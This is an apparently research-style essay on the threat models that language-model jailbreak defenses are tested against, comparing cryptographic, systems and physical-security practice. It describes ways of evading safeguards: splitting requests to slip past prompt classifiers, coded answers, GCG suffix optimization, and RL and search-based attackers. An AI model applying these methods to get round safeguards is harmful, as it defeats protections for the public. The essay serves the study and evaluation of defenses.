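# What Threat Model a Language Model Jailbreak Defense Should Be Tested Against

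## Jailbreaks, safeguards and the parts of a threat model

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a language model to give help its safeguards are meant to withhold. The help might be working malware, a step in making a nerve agent, or just a tasteless joke. Developers respond with defenses, also called safeguards, which range from training the model to banning accounts. Developers and outside researchers then attack these defenses and report how well they work.

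Such a report means little unless readers know who the attackers were, because a defense that stops everyone who pastes in a prompt from a web forum may fail against every attacker who has a month and a budget. Security engineers record this in a threat model, which states what a defense protects, from whom, what that attacker knows and can do, and what counts as a break.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

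Discussions of jailbreaks often include prompt injection, since both work through text that a model should not have obeyed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the intent of the model's designer, while in a prompt injection, a third party works against the intent of the user. For example, when a user asks an AI assistant to summarize an inbox, one of the emails might contain hidden instructions to forward the rest to a stranger.

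Some sources distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections differently. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes a jailbreak as one kind of direct prompting attack, in which the attacker is the system's primary user. It uses "indirect prompt injection" for attacks that tamper with documents or web pages the model will read. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey), define a jailbreak by its target, the model's safety training, and an injection by its mechanism, overriding an application's or a user's instructions. Under these definitions an attack can be both, but a customer who persuades a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor has carried out only an injection, because the attack breaks the shop's rules without targeting the model's safety training.

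For a threat model, the attacker's position matters more than the mechanism of the attack. A jailbreaker holds the account, so the provider can count that person's requests, ask for identification and close the account. Someone who poisons a web page may have no account, and banning the account used in the attack would punish the victim. Attacks by third parties therefore need a separate threat model.

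### What each layer of a defense has to go on

Large developers stack several defenses, an approach known as defense in depth. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes such a stack for Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026. The layers use different evidence, so they fail against different people.

The first safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline certain requests. The model then applies this training to everything in the conversation. According to NIST, manual jailbreaks tend to exploit one of two gaps. Some create a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to be safe. Others phrase a request in a form that the model understands but its safety training didn't cover. Developers have narrowed these gaps. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests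 in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor.

Classifiers are separate, usually smaller AI systems that check the traffic and can block a reply. What they catch depends on what they receive. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier Anthropic system that used one classifier for the prompt and another for the response. Attackers got past the prompt classifier by breaking a request into fragments and scattering them through innocent material. They got past the response classifier, which did not receive the prompt, by having the model answer in coded vocabulary that looks harmless without the question. Anthropic replaced both with an exchange classifier, which checks the response together with the prompt while the model is still writing. A later version adds a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's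 internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to each word). The probe screens all traffic using little computation and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Anthropic reports that the whole arrangement adds about 1% to the computation required.

Decomposition is the splitting of a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. If the requests are spread over many conversations, a classifier that judges one conversation sees little evidence of the harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists among its threats the user who combines individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products. Monitoring across conversations is the safeguard that can find such a pattern. But much of it runs after the model has already given some of the help, and a provider has no record of what the same person asked a competitor's model.

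When monitoring flags an account, a provider can ban it or, as OpenAI does with accounts it rates as higher risk, have the model refuse a broader range of requests. A ban is less effective if the user can easily open a new account, and identity checks make that harder. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program gives vetted security professionals more precise safeguards that interfere with their work less often. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual members must pass a government ID check and, since September 1, 2026, log in with a hardware-backed passkey. These checks verify who holds an account but can't predict what that person will ask, and a thief who takes over a vetted account gets its privileges.

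Restricted release is the bluntest layer of defense. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model but has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners, so nobody else can send it prompts.

Published tests often cover only one layer of this stack. OpenAI states that the jailbreak tests in the Astra system card attack the bare model, without the production classifiers. Other tests attack a classifier with no account monitoring behind it. Both kinds of result are informative, but an attacker on the public service faces all the layers at once.

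### The parts of a threat model

The first part of a threat model is the asset, the thing the defense protects. In most of computer security the asset is data or a machine, but here it is a kind of help the model can give. The value of that help depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other tools available. Anthropic applies this idea to Fable 5, whose classifiers aim to stop people from using it to find software vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, while allowing much of the easier work.

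An attacker may want a single answer or help over a long series of exchanges. For biological weapons, OpenAI considers both a novice who pursues a known pathogen and an expert who pursues a new one. The company worries less about a single response that gets past one layer of safeguards, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. Much of the defense depends on this hypothesis about attackers.

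Attackers differ in how much access they have to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how to change an input to make a wanted answer more likely. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Nasr and colleagues separate black-box services that return only text from those that also return probabilities, which show whether a failed attempt came closer. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, call access with probabilities gray-box. White-box attacks matter even for closed models because, as NIST notes, an attack found on a model with public weights sometimes also works on a model whose weights are private. An attacker who can retrain the model has even more power, but many jailbreak studies exclude such attackers. For instance, *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, assumes an attacker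 who cannot fine-tune the model or write the opening words of its answer.

An attacker's knowledge of the defense is separate from their access to the system. Someone who can only use a chat window may still have read the paper that describes the classifier behind it. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which proposes a defense that rewrites prompts, distinguishes a "defense-unaware" attacker, who prepares jailbreaks for the raw model, from a "defense-aware" one, who knows that a prompt-level defense is active but not its exact rule. The paper calls the aware attacker realistic but tests its defense only against the unaware one. Cryptographers would instead assume that the attacker knows the design, following Kerckhoffs's principle.

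An attacker can be skilled in the harmful field without being skilled at manipulating language models, and vice versa. Anthropic scores the two skills on separate axes in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks. For example, a chemist may give up after the third refusal, while a hobbyist who breaks models for fun may not know whether the resulting chemistry works.

A threat model also includes a query budget, the number of requests an attacker can send before running out of money, time or accounts. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), which concerns people who copy a model by training another on its answers, counts only calls to the provider and treats the attacker's own computing as free. The same split suits jailbreaks, because a provider can meter requests but not the attacker's hardware. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports the budget as its result, the expected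 number of dollars an attacker spends before finding a reusable jailbreak. Nasr and colleagues assume the attacker has ample computing, since they want to know whether a defense works, not how much it costs to beat.

A success rate should be reported with the attacker's budget, because the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt gets through with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, then at least one of *n* attempts gets through with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a defense that misses one attempt in a thousand, the chance of at least one success is about 2% with 20 attempts, 63% with 1,000, and over 99% with 5,000. Real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from failure, which raises these probabilities, and providers ban accounts, which lowers them.

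Whether the attack or the defense comes first also changes what a test measures. A static attack set is a fixed list of known attack prompts that predate the defense, so the defense's designers may have trained against them. In an adaptive attack, the defense comes first, and the attacker designs or tunes an attack against that specific defense. On a live service, attackers and defenders take turns responding to each other. For example, after a reported bypass of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

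The last part of a threat model is the definition of a break. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behavior and little else. A universal jailbreak is one method that unblocks a wide range of the harmful tasks a defense covers. It is more worrying because an attacker doesn't have to start again at every step of a project. Definitions differ on how wide the range must be. On the leaderboard, a jailbreak must work on a set fraction of the requests in a domain. Cunningham and colleagues define "universal" as consistent success on a majority of target questions, but their headline result is that no attack on their final system drew out answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's.

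The choice of bar can determine whether a system is judged to have a universal jailbreak. In tests of an intermediate version, red-teamers (people a developer invites to attack its own system) found five attacks that met a lower bar, which required answers to more than five questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. None met the higher bar of answering every question in close to full detail. The grading method also affects results. When Hong and colleagues had automated judges rescore the same outputs, the measured success rate changed with the description of the harmful behavior the judges were given.

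### One classifier, three attackers

Suppose a developer puts a single exchange classifier in front of a model. It covers cyberattacks, roughly within the limits Anthropic published for Fable 5, and misses one ordinary attempt in a thousand. The three attackers below are hypothetical, and records of real misuse may well show different kinds of people.

| Part | Bored teenager | Fraud gang | Well-funded expert group |
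|---|---|---|---|
| Asset at stake | A few lines of crude malware | Phishing that delivers malware; scam scripts | Help with new attacks on hardened systems |
| Goal | A screenshot for friends | Profit, at volume | A complete intrusion |
| Access | Chat window, text only | Text only, through many accounts | Text only, plus open-weight models to practice on |
| Knowledge of the defense | None | Whatever trial and error teaches | The published design, and perhaps a home-built copy |
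| Skill | Little of either kind | Good at fraud, fair at prompting | High in both |
| Budget | One evening, 20 attempts | 1,000 attempts, if they pay | Months, with automated tools |
| Order of moves | Reuses prompts older than the defense | Adapts until a ban, then opens new accounts | Studies the defense, then attacks in secret |
| What counts as a break | One forbidden answer | Output cheaper than the alternatives | A reusable method that nobody reports |

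The classifier is robust against the teenager in the everyday sense. Twenty borrowed prompts have about a 2% chance of success, and a static attack set imitates the teenager's behavior fairly well.

At the same miss rate, the gang has a 63% chance of getting at least one request through in a thousand attempts. Whether that counts as failure depends on how much the attack cost the gang, including the accounts it used up, and whether a weaker model with no classifier would have worked as well. A success rate also doesn't show which harms the classifier covers. Anthropic's cyber classifiers aim to block phishing that delivers malware, but fraud and social engineering without malware are outside their scope. If the gang only wants persuasive letters to pensioners, even a flawless version of this classifier wouldn't protect the victims.

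The one-in-a-thousand figure is nearly meaningless for the expert group, because it describes ordinary attempts and the group is searching for one that works nearly every time. Results from the intermediate system that Cunningham and colleagues tested support this. Participants in the bounty program, which rewarded successful attacks, found no jailbreak that answered every question in near-full detail, but expert red-teamers outside the program did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. To be robust against this group, a defense would have to make the search take more time than the group has, or another layer would have to catch the search before it succeeds.

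A developer cannot simply prepare for the strongest attacker and count the others as covered, because stricter safeguards also refuse more legitimate requests. The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* flags 0.05% of production traffic. For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately widened the range of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block, and accepted that this would frustrate users. Such refusals are easier to justify when the expected attacker is more capable. A developer who prepares for the wrong attacker will either refuse legitimate requests for no benefit or leave dangerous people a way in, so the developer has to decide which attacker a test should represent.

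## How security fields choose the attacker, and what jailbreak research borrowed

Other security fields have long had established ways of choosing the attacker, which differ from field to field. Cryptographers define security against every attacker whose resources stay under a stated limit. Engineers who protect computer systems work from a list of likely intruders and the ways they could get in. Laboratories that rate safes give a crew a set of tools and time their attempt to break in. Jailbreak researchers took much of their vocabulary from cryptography, but it reached them through a decade of research on fooling image classifiers, which had changed it.

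### Cryptography: every attacker within a bound

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set six requirements for a cipher that a whole army could use. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and can fall into the enemy's hands without harm. He meant the secrecy of the tables, code books and machines, not of the key, which the correspondents can change. Too many officers would carry this material for it to stay hidden through a campaign, even if every clerk were honest. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put the principle more briefly as "The enemy knows the system," quoted on the Tel Aviv University page *Kerckhoffs' Principle*.

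Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries argued that a cipher was good enough if it took three or four hours to break, because wartime orders matter for only that long. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages stay sensitive for longer, such as one from a besieged commander to the army coming to rescue him. Worse, an enemy who has worked out one message can immediately read every later one in the same key. Changing the key often would help in theory, but he didn't trust an army to keep doing so in a long war.

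A jailbreak also keeps working until someone changes the system. A chat service provider can do that more easily than Kerckhoffs's army could, because it can replace a classifier on its own servers without sending anything to scattered officers. It loses that advantage for any model whose weights it publishes.

Most jailbreak defenses have no clear equivalent of a modern cipher's key, the short random string that contains everything secret and that users can replace in a moment. *AlcaTRAz* also describes a "rule-aware" attacker, who knows the exact rewriting rule and can optimize against it, and claims no robustness against this attacker. Excluding this attacker is fair if the operator can easily replace the rule and attackers can't infer it from the replies, because the rule then works like a key. Otherwise the rule is part of the system, and by Kerckhoffs's principle a tester should assume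 the attacker knows it.

Modern cryptographers define the attacker as a player in a game. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, describes the standard setup, in which a challenger runs the scheme honestly and an adversary tries to break it, often using an "oracle" that answers only certain kinds of question. In the indistinguishability game, the challenger encrypts one of two messages and the adversary, who sees only the encrypted text, guesses which. Random guessing wins half the time, so the scheme is secure if no efficient adversary wins with probability above 1/2 + negl(*κ*). The security parameter *κ* is roughly the length of the key, and negl(*κ*) is a quantity that shrinks toward zero as *κ* grows.

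This definition covers any attack that runs in the allowed time and goes through the stated interface, including methods nobody has invented yet. It does not cover attacks outside that interface. In *Afterword by Matt Blaze*, written for a book on cryptography, Blaze warns readers not to mistake the difficulty of breaking a cipher for the security of the system around it. A real attacker can also plant a virus, exploit a bug in the operating system, or blackmail whoever holds the key.

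### Systems security: assets, entry points and likely intruders

Systems engineers draw the system, mark what is worth protecting and where outsiders' input comes in, and then consider who might want to attack it. *Fast, Cheap, Good* (2023), a paper on how practitioners do this threat modeling, notes that software is too varied for a complete checklist, so they rely on informed speculation. It also argues for less precise methods, which may find more threats if more people use them more often.

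Engineers use STRIDE, a mnemonic from Microsoft, to look for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A thief who takes over a vetted researcher's account at an AI company is spoofing. A jailbreak fits the list less neatly, but it is closest to elevation of privilege, since the user gets help that the account doesn't entitle them to.

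An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of reaching it on the branches. If any one of several branches is enough, the attacker's cost is the cost of the cheapest one. If a branch requires several steps, their costs add up. For example, if someone who wants working malware could jailbreak a guarded model for $5,000 or get the same code from an unguarded one for $50, the cost at the root is $50. It stays at $50 even if the guarded model's developer makes the jailbreak ten times as expensive.

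Analysts should check speculation about attackers against real cases. MITRE, an American nonprofit, maintains ATT&CK, a catalog of techniques that intruders have used, and ATLAS, a companion catalog for attacks on AI systems that also includes demonstrations by security researchers. These catalogs keep analysts from inventing exotic attackers while ignoring common ones, but they are less useful for anticipating methods that no one has recorded. An overlooked entry point is an obvious example of what the textbook *Computer Security and the Internet* calls "model-reality gaps", in a section that follows its treatment of STRIDE and attack trees.

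### Physical security: minutes against listed tools

*Security Principles*, from Berkeley's computer security course CS 161, teaches that security is economics, so nobody should put a $100 lock on a $1 item. In its example, a TL-15 safe, which resists common tools for 15 minutes, might cost $3,000, and a TL-30 safe, which resists them for 30 minutes, might cost $5,000.

The American standard behind those labels, ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005), also specifies which parts of the safe the crew may attack and which tools they may use. For a TL-15 rating they attack the door and front face, and for a TL-15X6 rating the door and body. TRTL-30 adds torches to the tools. The retailer Safe and Vault Store explains that only "net working time" counts, so the clock stops whenever no tool is touching the safe. A real burglary with the same tools therefore takes longer than the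 time on the label.

European laboratories work along similar lines. *Secure storage units* (Standards Malaysia, 2014), which adopts a European standard, sets rules for the testing team, lists attack tools in an annex and gives a procedure for converting operating time into a resistance value. The European committee also revised the attacker it assumes, adding a gas explosion test for cash machine safes in the 2012 edition. For safes that have already survived an explosive charge, that edition changed the definition of a break from complete access to partial access.

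Safes are rated by how long they resist attack, which makes sense because a safe only has to hold until a guard arrives. Developers could similarly report how many hours of expert work a jailbreak takes and rely on monitoring to notice the attempt. Such a rating would suit the discovery of a method better than its later use, because a jailbreaker can often paste the same text again, whereas a burglar has to drill each new safe. Monitoring would also miss much of the jailbreaker's work, since it can be done on a downloaded model.

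### A jailbreak defense as a game

We can adapt the cryptographer's game to jailbreaks. Let *D* be the model together with every safeguard under test, *G* a set of harmful goals, and *H* a judge that decides whether the attacker's exchange with *D* yields harmful help toward a goal in *G*.

1. The challenger sets up *D* and gives the attacker some knowledge *k*, which might be nothing, the published design, or the full weights.
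2. The attacker sends up to *q* queries, choosing each after seeing the earlier replies, and spends at most *t* on computing in between.
3. The attacker wins if *H* finds harmful help for some goal in *G*.

The defense is secure for these settings if every attacker who stays within *q*, *t* and *k* has at most probability *e* of winning.

Showing that a defense holds against every attacker is difficult mostly because an attack success rate describes only one attacker, so it gives only a lower bound on what the best attacker would achieve. If a fixed attack fails in all of *n* independent trials, its true success probability is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For example, 3,000 straight failures would put that probability below about 0.1%, but this bound doesn't apply to any other attack.

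The definition also helps catch bad tests. An attacker with more queries, computing power or knowledge can always imitate one with less, so raising these limits can't lower the best attacker's chance of winning. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call a reported result that breaks this rule "hardness inversion". For example, if a defense looks stronger against an attacker who has the model's weights than against one who doesn't, the tester probably used a poor attack.

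A jailbreak game needs counterparts to two of cryptography's conditions. First, the encryption game gives the attacker no credit for the half of the rounds that guessing would win. The corresponding baseline in a jailbreak game is whatever the attacker could have done without *D*, so a judge that ignores uplift will count textbook chemistry as a break. Second, encryption must let the rightful reader decrypt. Without a similar condition, a model that refuses every request would be perfectly secure, so the jailbreak game also needs a limit on false refusals. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors that look for jailbreaks in a model's internal activations, sets such a limit by comparing detectors when they may flag 5% of harmless traffic, and again at 1%.

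Few papers specify the rest. The table shows what five recent papers state in their threat models. One of them, *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), audits defenses that screen or rewrite the prompt.

| Paper | Knowledge (*k*) | Queries (*q*) | Computing (*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond AUROC* | No access to the detector | No number | No number |
| *AlcaTRAz* | Three levels, of which it tests the weakest | No number | No number |
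| *Breaking the Assumptions* | Doesn't know which defense is in place | No number | No number |
| Damianakis and Psounis | Black-box or white-box | No number | No number |
| Nasr and colleagues | The system's design, with three levels of access | No number | "Large" |

None of these threat models specifies *e*, the failure rate the defender would accept. The omission matters because *e* applies to each attacker, and a popular service has many. If 10,000 people each have a 1% chance of breaking the defense, about 100 will succeed. Cryptographers avoid this problem by making *e* so small that even the largest realistic number of attackers is unlikely to produce one success.

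*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) examines attacks that come in many variants, such as PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly revises prompts aimed at another. Papers usually report the success rate of the best single variant. But the other variants succeed on prompts that the best one misses, so an attacker who runs them all can reach more of *G* than the reported rate implies.

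Even if a developer set every term, there would still be no proof of security. A cryptographic proof typically shows that anyone who broke the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is out of reach, and nobody has shown this for jailbreaking. The developer also has no security parameter *κ* to increase. Nasr and colleagues would not call a defense secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in 24 hours.

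The winning condition is another obstacle because *H* has no formal definition. Whether a paragraph about pathogens is harmful depends on its accuracy, who reads it and what information is already available. Gilmer and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem with images, where no known function decides whether an altered image still shows the same content. Developers therefore have to rely on testing, which can show that a defense is broken but can't show that every attacker would fail.

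### What came over from image classifiers

Jailbreak papers took the terms "white-box" and "black-box" from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker designs to make a machine-learning model err. Interest in these examples grew after a 2014 paper showed that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel it. Gilmer and colleagues take their levels of attacker knowledge from a 2016 paper by Nicolas Papernot and others. In that paper, the white-box attacker has the training data as well as the model's internals, and a stricter black-box setting limits the number of requests the attacker can make.

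More than fifty defense papers, by their count, shared one set of rules. The attacker receives a random image *x* with correct label *y* and may add a change *δ* of limited size, looking for

*δ*\* = arg max *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*), subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*.

*L* measures how wrong the model is, and ‖*δ*‖ might be the largest change to any one pixel. The researcher then reports how often *x* + *δ*\* fools the model. Since pixels can change by tiny amounts, the gradient shows which way to push each one, and an algorithm that takes little compute can use it to find *δ*\*. Nasr and colleagues recall that such algorithms beat defenses far more reliably than any human could. Researchers could therefore approximate the strongest attacker by running code.

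Very little of this holds for text. The limit on *ε* has no purpose, because a jailbreaker doesn't have to start from an existing input or hide changes from a human observer. Gilmer and colleagues rank attackers by what they may submit, from imperceptible changes to any input at all. A jailbreaker belongs near the unrestricted end, because the prompt can be as strange as the attacker likes, provided the answer is useful.

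Gradients also help less with text, because a word can't be changed by a small amount. GCG, the best-known gradient attack on language models, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to tune a suffix of 20 tokens (word fragments). Nasr and colleagues still find gradient methods unreliable, and report that expert humans routinely outdo automated attacks through creative trial and error. Running GCG unchanged against a new defense may therefore be a much weaker test than having a patient person attack it. The adaptive attacks that broke 12 published defenses had to be tuned to each one.

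Machine learning security papers were already using terms such as "white-box" and "black-box" inconsistently when jailbreak researchers adopted them. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Some white-box attackers knew the training data and others didn't, and one paper's "gray-box" attacker was equivalent to another's white-box attacker. One paper described its black-box attacker, in a single sentence, as having no access to the target model but having access to its programming interface.

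It was also often unclear what the box contained. Real attackers face a whole system, not only a model, and a jailbreaker might have the model's weights but know nothing about the classifier in front of it. Apruzzese and colleagues would drop labels such as "white-box" and "black-box" and state perfect, limited or zero knowledge separately for each component, which would make *k* in the game above a list.

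### The worst-case argument

Advocates of worst-case testing argue that a test should assume a strong attacker who knows the defense. Their best evidence is the record of image defenses. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) circumvented seven of the nine defenses that one major conference had accepted that year. Many had only made gradients useless to the standard attacks, and the models still made errors that other attacks could find. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) warn that research on language models risks repeating this pattern of ad hoc defenses that look effective until somebody evaluates them properly.

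The argument also rests on how attacks spread. A beginner can copy in a minute a jailbreak that an expert may have needed a month to find, and collections of working prompts circulate publicly. Kerckhoffs made much the same point about a cipher in which one successful break lets an attacker read every later message. Testing only against attacks that beginners could devise themselves would miss the expert attacks they can copy.

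Even a worst-case threat model limits what the attacker can do, and good papers state those limits. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) gives its attacker access to the weights, activations and gradients of a small Llama model, but the attacker cannot alter the weights or the defender's calibration examples. The defense raised an alarm only when two internal signals, one for toxic content and one for jailbreaking, were both high, so an attacker who knows this needs to suppress only one of them.

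Those who favor realistic attackers reply that a worst-case test covers only the attacks its rules allow. In 2018 the best defense for a standard set of handwritten digits had survived every attack that respected the limit on *ε*. Gilmer and colleagues ignored the limit and changed background pixels, leaving the digit readable, and the defense failed every time. They also tried drawing a line across the image at a random angle, which required no knowledge of the model. The median number of tries before an error was six.

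In many of the defenses they surveyed, training the model to resist tiny perturbations raised its error rate on ordinary images, so an attacker who simply submitted unaltered pictures and hoped for a mistake would do better than before. Testing against a strong attacker therefore covers weaker ones only if the strong attacker is allowed all of their moves. A jailbreak test that optimizes nonsense suffixes in a single message doesn't cover someone who persuades a model over twenty messages. *How (not) to hack AI?*, the abstract of a 2025 workshop talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the jailbreak literature focuses too much on advanced optimization and gives little attention to the very common multi-turn attacker.

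### The realism argument

On the realist view, a test should assume an attacker who exists or plausibly might. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product where an attacker would need to make an imperceptible change and found no compelling case. A criminal who wanted a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. He wouldn't need to alter it so subtly that only the car would misread it, as in a popular example used to motivate the research. Pirates who stream boxing matches past copyright filters make visible changes, such as cropping the picture or filming a television screen, and their viewers don't mind.

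Apruzzese and colleagues looked for real attackers among 9,174 web pages that a commercial phishing detector could not confidently classify in July 2022. Two of the researchers went through about half of the pages until they had 100 that might be deliberate evasions. These used old, easy tricks, such as altered company names (25 pages), blurred logos (23) and cropping (20). The researchers found no sign that the attackers had used gradients.

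This evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The sample contained only pages that had left the detector uncertain, so it excluded any attack that the detector confidently labeled harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell an optimized image from a lucky guess without asking the attacker. On their poster for the paper, they allow that real attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)".

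Their account of Facebook's spam defenses is more useful for studying jailbreaks. Most papers attack the classifier that reads content, which is the last of four layers. Earlier layers check for automation, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual patterns of activity, and a spammer who gets blocked usually can't tell which layer blocked them. An attack that needs thousands of rapid queries may fail at the first layer, however clever it is.

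They also question whether query counts measure an attacker's effort. In a 2021 contest to sneak ten phishing pages past seven detectors, four teams got perfect scores, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners, two professional researchers, finished on day 42, while the individual who used 608 queries was done by day 12. The winners had waited to see how others did, so the 42 days overstate their work. Even so, the team with 9,982 queries probably automated them with little human effort. The jailbreak game above has the same problem, since it limits queries and computing but not a person's time or skill.

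One answer from advocates of worst-case testing is that the gradient saves the tester time, but an attacker can get the same result without it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an adversary who tries random changes and keeps the best, which is slower but requires no knowledge of the model. The size of the slowdown matters a great deal if the provider is counting queries.

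Chat services are also easier to probe than the systems in the realists' examples. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) uses the realism argument to question resource-intensive defenses for network intrusion detectors, partly because outsiders can't query those detectors. Anyone can query a chatbot and get an immediate reply in full sentences, so a jailbreaker learns far more from each failed attempt than a spammer does.

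Past incidents also reveal little about attackers who have not yet appeared. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this for research, where they consider it appropriate to assume an attacker with perfect knowledge. They object to companies spending on unlikely threats while common ones get through. *Breaking the Assumptions* justifies testing against weak attackers in a way that a worst-case advocate could accept, because a defense that fails against off-the-shelf prompts can't be called robust against anyone more capable. Passing such a test doesn't show that a defense would stop stronger attackers, so it should then be tested against them.

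Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the Gilmer paper who dissented from part of it, suggested weighting the cases with and without an attacker by how often attackers appear, since assuming they never do is too optimistic and assuming they always do is too pessimistic. For one hardened image model, the extra robustness was worth the lost accuracy only if attackers of the specified kind made up at least 7.1% of the traffic.

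The same calculation works for jailbreaks once it includes the size of the harm. Let *π* be the share of requests that come from attackers. Suppose a stricter safeguard lowers an attacker's chance of success by *b* and raises the false refusal rate by *f*. The safeguard is worth having if *π* × *b* × (harm from a break) exceeds (1 − *π*) × *f* × (harm from a false refusal). If one request in 100,000 is an attack, *b* is 50 percentage points and *f* is 0.1 points, then a break has to do about 200 times as much harm as a false refusal. A break on a request about nerve agents surely does that much harm, but one on a request for a tasteless joke doesn't. However, *b* depends on who carried out the test, since the same safeguard might lower the chance of success by 50 points for an attacker using borrowed prompts and by close to zero for an expert who has studied it.

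## Laboratory attacks with more access, more computing or knowledge of the defense

In a laboratory, researchers can give an attacker one advantage at a time, such as the model's weights, a larger computing budget, or the paper that describes the defense, and measure how much it helps. Most published defenses do badly in such tests, including many that stopped nearly every attack their own designers tried. But these attackers often have information that a person using a chat window lacks, such as the suspicion score a filter gave their last attempt, and they don't risk losing their accounts.

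### Four ways to find an attack

Nasr and colleagues describe all the main attack methods as the same loop. The attacker proposes inputs, scores them by how close they came to working, keeps the best and builds new proposals from them. The methods differ in who or what proposes the inputs and in what the attacker must be able to see to score them.

Gradient attacks need the model's weights. GCG (short for Greedy Coordinate Gradient) adds a suffix *s* of 20 tokens to a forbidden request *p* and looks for the suffix that makes a chosen reply *y*\* as likely as possible:

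*s*\* = arg max log *P*(*y*\* | *p*, *s*).

For a jailbreak, *y*\* is usually the opening of a compliant answer, because a model that has started to comply tends to continue. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible suffixes of this length, and each can be changed by a single token in 640,000 ways. The gradient gives a rough estimate of which changes would help, so at each step GCG tries a batch of promising ones on the model and keeps the best. The attacker runs all 256,000 queries on their own hardware, so a provider would see none of them. Against a closed model, the attack succeeds only if a suffix found on an open model also works there.

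In a reinforcement-learning attack, the attacker trains a second language model to write the prompts. Nasr and colleagues gave this model five attempts per session, showing it the target's reply and a score after each one, and ran 32 sessions per case. They then adjusted the model's weights to make high-scoring prompts more likely. The attack needs no access to the target's weights, but it needs a score that improves gradually, and a poorly designed score can mislead the researchers. Against StruQ, a defense that trains a model to ignore instructions hidden in data, the attacking model learned that repeating a string many times made the target likely to echo it. This raised the score but told the researchers nothing about the defense.

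Search attacks also use a language model to write prompts, but do not change its weights. Nasr and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite the more promising past attempts, eight at a time, based on how the target had responded. Another model graded each attempt from 1 to 10, because recording only success or failure would not distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts. The search could send up to 800 queries per case, but it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.

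Human attackers need only a text box and some feedback. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could see the target's reasoning and actions before trying again. Developers of deployed systems also test them with human attackers. For example, Cunningham and colleagues used red-teamers recruited through the bug-bounty company HackerOne and testers from the British and American government AI institutes and the nonprofit FAR.AI. However, people work slowly and their skill varies widely.

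Researchers call many of these attackers "adaptive", a word that covers two separate abilities. *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on protecting AI agents from prompt injection, uses "defense-adaptive" for attackers who know how the defense works and "iterative-adaptive" for those who revise their attempts after seeing the results. An attacker who runs GCG unchanged against a new defense is iterative but makes no use of how that defense works. Another attacker might read the defense's paper and write one prompt without iterating. A threat model should specify which of these abilities the attacker has.

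### A limit on strange text

Jailbreak attacks were hard to compare because researchers had no shared limit on them, like the limit on how much an attack may change an image. GCG produces gibberish, while PAIR has a language model write readable prompts, and each paper reported a different mix of success, speed and fluency. *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) proposed a common limit on how unnatural a prompt may look.

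They measured this with an N-gram model, which is a table of how often short sequences of tokens occur in real text. They built theirs from a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code, scientific papers and Reddit posts, using pairs of adjacent tokens. The probability of a token *w*ᵢ, given the one before it, is

*P*(*w*ᵢ | *w*ᵢ₋₁) = *C*(*w*ᵢ₋₁, *w*ᵢ) / *C*(*w*ᵢ₋₁),

where *C* is the number of occurrences. They added one to the count of every pair so that an unseen pair wouldn't have a probability of zero. The perplexity of eight consecutive tokens is then the geometric mean of 1/*P* over the seven pairs they contain:

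PPL = [∏ 1/*P*(*w*ᵢ | *w*ᵢ₋₁)]^(1/7), for *i* = 2 to 8.

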